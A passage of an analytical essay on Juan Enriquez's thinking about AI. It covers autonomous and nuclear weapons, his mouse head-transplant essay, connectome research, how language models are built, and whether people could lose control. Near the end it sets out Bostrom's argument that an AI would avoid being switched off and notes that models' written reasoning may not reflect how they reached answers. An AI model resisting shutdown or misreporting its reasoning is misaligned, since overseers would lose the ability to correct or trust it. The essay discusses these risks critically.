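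A rule from fiction is weak support for a claim about real weapons. No army has adopted it, and engineers do not know how to build a machine that reliably recognises harm in every situation. Asimov based his plots on the ways the laws go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. They give the order so casually that it is only as strong as the robot's drive to protect itself, and the robot circles the pool while the men's protection from the sun fails.

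The rule also doesn't explain what is wrong with autonomy in particular, since a remotely piloted robot that kills someone has hurt a person just as surely as one that picked its own target. Critics of autonomous weapons have better arguments. When a machine attacks a wedding party by mistake, it may be unclear who is responsible, and two sides with fast automatic weapons could escalate a clash before anyone had time to stop it. Wallach's worry about an accident is another of these arguments. But the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines do not panic or take revenge, and might therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Answering him requires evidence about how such weapons behave in combat, not just Asimov's rule.

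Henrickson criticises Enriquez's book for overlooking fiction, because many people work through moral questions in novels and films. Her point counts in his favour when he draws on Asimov. Asimov's stories show how a simple instruction can fail in a situation its author did not foresee, which is a good reason to be wary of autonomous weapons, and a better one than the rule Enriquez took from the stories.

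Enriquez proposed no ban, treaty or requirement for human approval. According to Sherman Teichman, another speaker at the event, Wallach had already written a statement of ethical concern about the problem for President Obama, together with Dirk Jameson, a former senior commander of US nuclear forces. The same issue came up five years later in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI is not reliable enough, though he accepted partly autonomous ones and thought that fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for defence. This objection is narrower than Enriquez's, because better engineering could remove it.

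### Nuclear weapons

Enriquez spent two sentences on Asimov and autonomous weapons, then two paragraphs of the transcript on nuclear weapons. He thought people had grown "crazy used to" nuclear weapons just as proliferation was becoming more likely, and should be using "every breath" of their day to stop single leaders from controlling these weapons. He said nothing as urgent about autonomous weapons or any other use of AI in that conversation. His priorities made sense in 2021, since existing nuclear arsenals could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day and no autonomous weapon could do anything comparable.

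His two objections are in tension. He is troubled that one person can decide to use nuclear weapons, but he considers autonomous weapons dangerous partly because they take that decision away from people. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which gives some reason to want a person involved. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would still leave the decision with the same few leaders whose power Enriquez finds intolerable.

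## What kind of mind does he expect AI to be, and could people lose control of it?

Enriquez seems to have written only once at any length about what an artificial mind would be like, in *Head Transplants?* (2015), his response to Edge's question about what its contributors thought of machines that think. The essay is mostly about surgery. He thought an experiment on mice could help show whether people will build AI by copying brains or will have to invent a different kind of mind, which might follow its own rules.

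### From mouse heads to machines

He starts with what surgeons can already do. In 2002 a drunk driver hit a teenager named Marcos Parra so hard that only the spinal cord and a few blood vessels still held his head on. The surgeon Curtis Dickman screwed the vertebrae back onto the base of the skull and joined the head and neck with part of the pelvic bone. Within six months Parra was playing basketball. Enriquez thought transplanting parts of a brain was a long way off, because of the texture of brain tissue and its trillions of connections, but that transplanting an animal's whole head might not be.

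From there the argument has four steps:

1. Surgeons put one mouse's head on another mouse's body, and the animal regains consciousness.
2. Researchers check whether it remembers what the donor of the head had learned, such as the way through a maze or a reaction to a certain smell.
3. If it does, knowledge can move from one body to another, and perhaps eventually into a chip. AI developers would "simply have to copy, merge, and augment existing data", and the remaining problem would be how best to connect biology to the machine.
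4. If mouse after mouse remembers nothing, knowledge may be unique to each organism. Copying a brain's wiring into a machine would then probably not produce a working intelligence, and developers would have to build a "parallel machine thought system" instead.

Enriquez expected a mind built from scratch to be far better than people at some tasks but unable to imitate some forms of human intelligence. He thought it would likely be "a new, distinct consciousness" on its own evolutionary track. How such machines think, feel and govern might have little to do with billions of years of animal and human learning, and they would not have to organise their society as people do.

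### What a transplant would show

The outcome of the mouse experiment is more predictable than he suggests. People whose spinal cord is severed at the neck lose most of the communication between brain and body, but they keep their memories. A transplanted head still contains its original brain, so most neuroscientists would expect a mouse that survived the operation in good health to remember the maze.

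If the mouse forgot, the surgery would be the obvious explanation, since brain cells start to die within minutes of losing oxygen. Suppose 20 mice learn a maze, then surgeons attach the heads of ten to new bodies and remove and reattach the heads of the other ten to their original bodies. If none remembers the maze, the operation probably erased the memories, and the experiment doesn't show whether knowledge is unique to an organism. Enriquez would have his evidence only if the mice with their original bodies remembered and the mice with new ones did not. The surgeons would also have to reconnect the spinal cords well enough for the mice to walk.

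Even a mouse that remembered everything would not bring anyone much closer to putting a mind on a chip, because surgeons would have moved the memory inside its original tissue without reading any of it. A contributor to Edge similarly argued that translating a mind from carbon to silicon takes much deeper understanding than copying it. People may manage to copy a brain in living tissue before they know how it works, just as people in China used a form of vaccination in the tenth century, long before anyone had heard of T-cells.

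In *Evolving Ourselves* (2015), Enriquez and Steve Gullans described tiny chips that Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT was building to read the brain directly. Each chip has thousands of needles a thousandth of an inch wide, which can measure, and perhaps alter, activity inside single neurons. The blogger charisstoma reposted the passage in *UPGRADING OUR BRAINS* (2017). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a chip with 5,000 needles, each following one neuron, would cover about one neuron in 17 million. Recording a neuron's activity also falls far short of knowing what a person remembers.

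Better evidence than a head transplant already existed. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues tagged the brain cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber. They then put the mice in a second chamber and gave them electric shocks while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. Back in the first chamber, the mice froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. So memories depend on particular cells, and researchers can tamper with those memories. But the team had to tag the cells while each mouse was forming the memory, and could not read memories from an unfamiliar brain.

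### The connectome

Enriquez imagines copying the brain's connectome, the complete map of its neurons and the connections between them. To map a connectome, researchers typically cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every cell from slice to slice. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map for a roundworm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 a consortium published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

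A map of this kind shows which neurons touch, but it gives only a rough idea of how strongly one affects another and misses most of the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. Decades after the worm's map came out, biologists still could not fully reproduce the worm's behaviour on a computer.

Research on the fly has been more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map of the fly's wiring to build a model in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. This is a small part of a fly's life, but it suggests that copied wiring can do something useful. It also makes Enriquez's choice between a working copy and a failed one seem too stark, because a copy might reproduce some abilities and lose others.

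### The route developers took

Today's leading AI systems came from neither of the routes in the essay. To build a language model, developers take an artificial neural network, essentially a huge set of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next fragment of text in books, web pages and computer code that people wrote. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answers more likely. Later, developers reward answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct. Image generators also learn from human-made pictures and captions.

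In a sense these developers did copy, merge and augment existing data, as Enriquez had hoped, but people had already got that data out of their brains by writing it down. Developers didn't need to know whether memories survive a transplant to build AI on a large scale.

His description of a separate machine mind partly fits language models. Unlike any animal, a model can run as thousands of identical copies at once, and it carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone gives it stored notes. But it learns about promises, insults and mortgages from people's accounts of them, so how it works depends heavily on human knowledge.

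It would be unfair to expect Enriquez to have foreseen ChatGPT in 2015, but the general method was already in use, because since 2006 Google's translation service had been learning from documents translated by people.

He also moves from intelligence to consciousness without giving an argument, and at one point joins the two with hyphens. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and hardly anyone thought it was conscious. People disagree about whether current models have any experience. The models' skill at a task does not settle the question, and a mouse remembering its maze would not settle it either.

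### Would people lose control?

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Enriquez does not use the phrase in the essay. He comes closest to the idea at the end, where he imagines machines with a society and rules of their own, which people presumably would not make.

A group can have its own way of life and still be under human control. Honeybees organise their society very differently from people, yet beekeepers take them by lorry to almond orchards. Whether people could control the machines would depend on how capable the machines were, what goals they had and whether anyone could switch them off. Enriquez does not discuss these factors, give a probability or date, or say whether a separate machine society would be bad for people.

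The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out a more direct argument a few months earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none if it is switched off. It need not resent people or have any feelings. Critics reply that developers may be able to build systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. If Bostrom is right, though, his argument would apply to a copied human brain as much as to an alien mind.

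A copied mind might not be safer, because it could keep a person's ambition and run faster than any person can think. Human leaders already worry Enriquez, who finds it intolerable that one of them alone can launch nuclear weapons.

An unfamiliar mind would pose a different problem for Enriquez's ethics, which rest on the Golden Rule. The rule works best among beings who want roughly the same things. For example, someone who hates being alone might keep a machine company for years without knowing whether it wanted company. If Enriquez is right that AI could be a new consciousness, people would need to learn what it wants before applying the rule to it.

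AI is not easy to supervise, even though it is trained on human-made data. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to check, but the written steps do not always match how the model reached its answer.

### Extinction and the singularity

Enriquez returned to mouse head transplants in his TED talk *What Will Humans Look Like in 100 Years?* (2016). By then a researcher in China was performing them by the hundred. Enriquez again described two possible outcomes, a blank slate or a mouse that still "recognizes Minnie Mouse". This time he related the question to space rather than AI, saying that if memory and consciousness can move, perhaps people could put them into a redesigned body that would last tens of thousands of years in space.

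He wanted such bodies because he thinks humans on Earth will very likely go extinct someday. He listed asteroids, supervolcanoes, solar flares and extreme swings in climate as threats, and concluded that people have a moral duty to diversify the species. He did not list AI, but that is weak evidence of what he thought about it, since his subject was the human body and most of the threats he listed had happened before in Earth's history.

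In the same talk, Enriquez described how the chemist Floyd Romesberg had added new letters to the genetic code, and he called the result "a parallel system to make life". He was delighted by it because it might allow life to adapt to other planets. He had also used "parallel" to describe machine thought in his 2015 essay, a year earlier, so he may not have meant it as a warning there either.

Enriquez's next published words on the subject were his entry in Edge's *WHAT IS THE LAST QUESTION?* (2018), for which the editor John Brockman asked contributors for the question they would like to be remembered by. His entire entry was "So, before The Singularity...?" The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict, and perhaps no longer control, what follows. Enriquez may have been asking what people should do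 before that point, or he may have been joking about what came before the Big Bang, since physicists also use "singularity" for the state from which the universe may have begun. On either reading, he gives no opinion about whether people will lose control of machines. On the same page, Bruno Giussani, a curator at TED, at least assumed that artificial superintelligence will arrive, asking how long the transition to a world with it will take.

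In November 2018 Enriquez sat on a panel in Geneva about the ethics of the future. CERN's announcement, *Future Ethics* (2018), lists two AI researchers as the other speakers, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath and Maja Pantic of Imperial College London. Bryson had argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should not build machines to which they would owe moral duties. Her argument would have been relevant if Enriquez raised his idea of a new consciousness, but the announcement does not record what anyone said.

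Enriquez discussed the singularity in a 90-minute interview with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov in October 2020. Danaylov's *Juan Enriquez on Right/Wrong* (2020) lists "AI and the technological singularity" as the last of many topics, but the summary does not include Enriquez's answer. The page has the recording but no transcript.

Enriquez seems to have made no published statement about superintelligence or human extinction through AI from 2023 to 2026, though he may have discussed both in untranscribed talks. The 2024 editorial he signed calls for human oversight when AI helps decide on peer review, careers and funding, which is a much smaller matter. Announcing his March 2026 talk, Long Now Boston wrote that people are starting to create "new alien intelligences" with AI, and that these evolve by themselves even faster than redesigned humans do. This is close to his 2015 idea of a separate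 machine mind, but the claim about speed is new and the words may be the organisers' own. People would have fewer chances to correct a system that chose its own changes, however human or alien it was.
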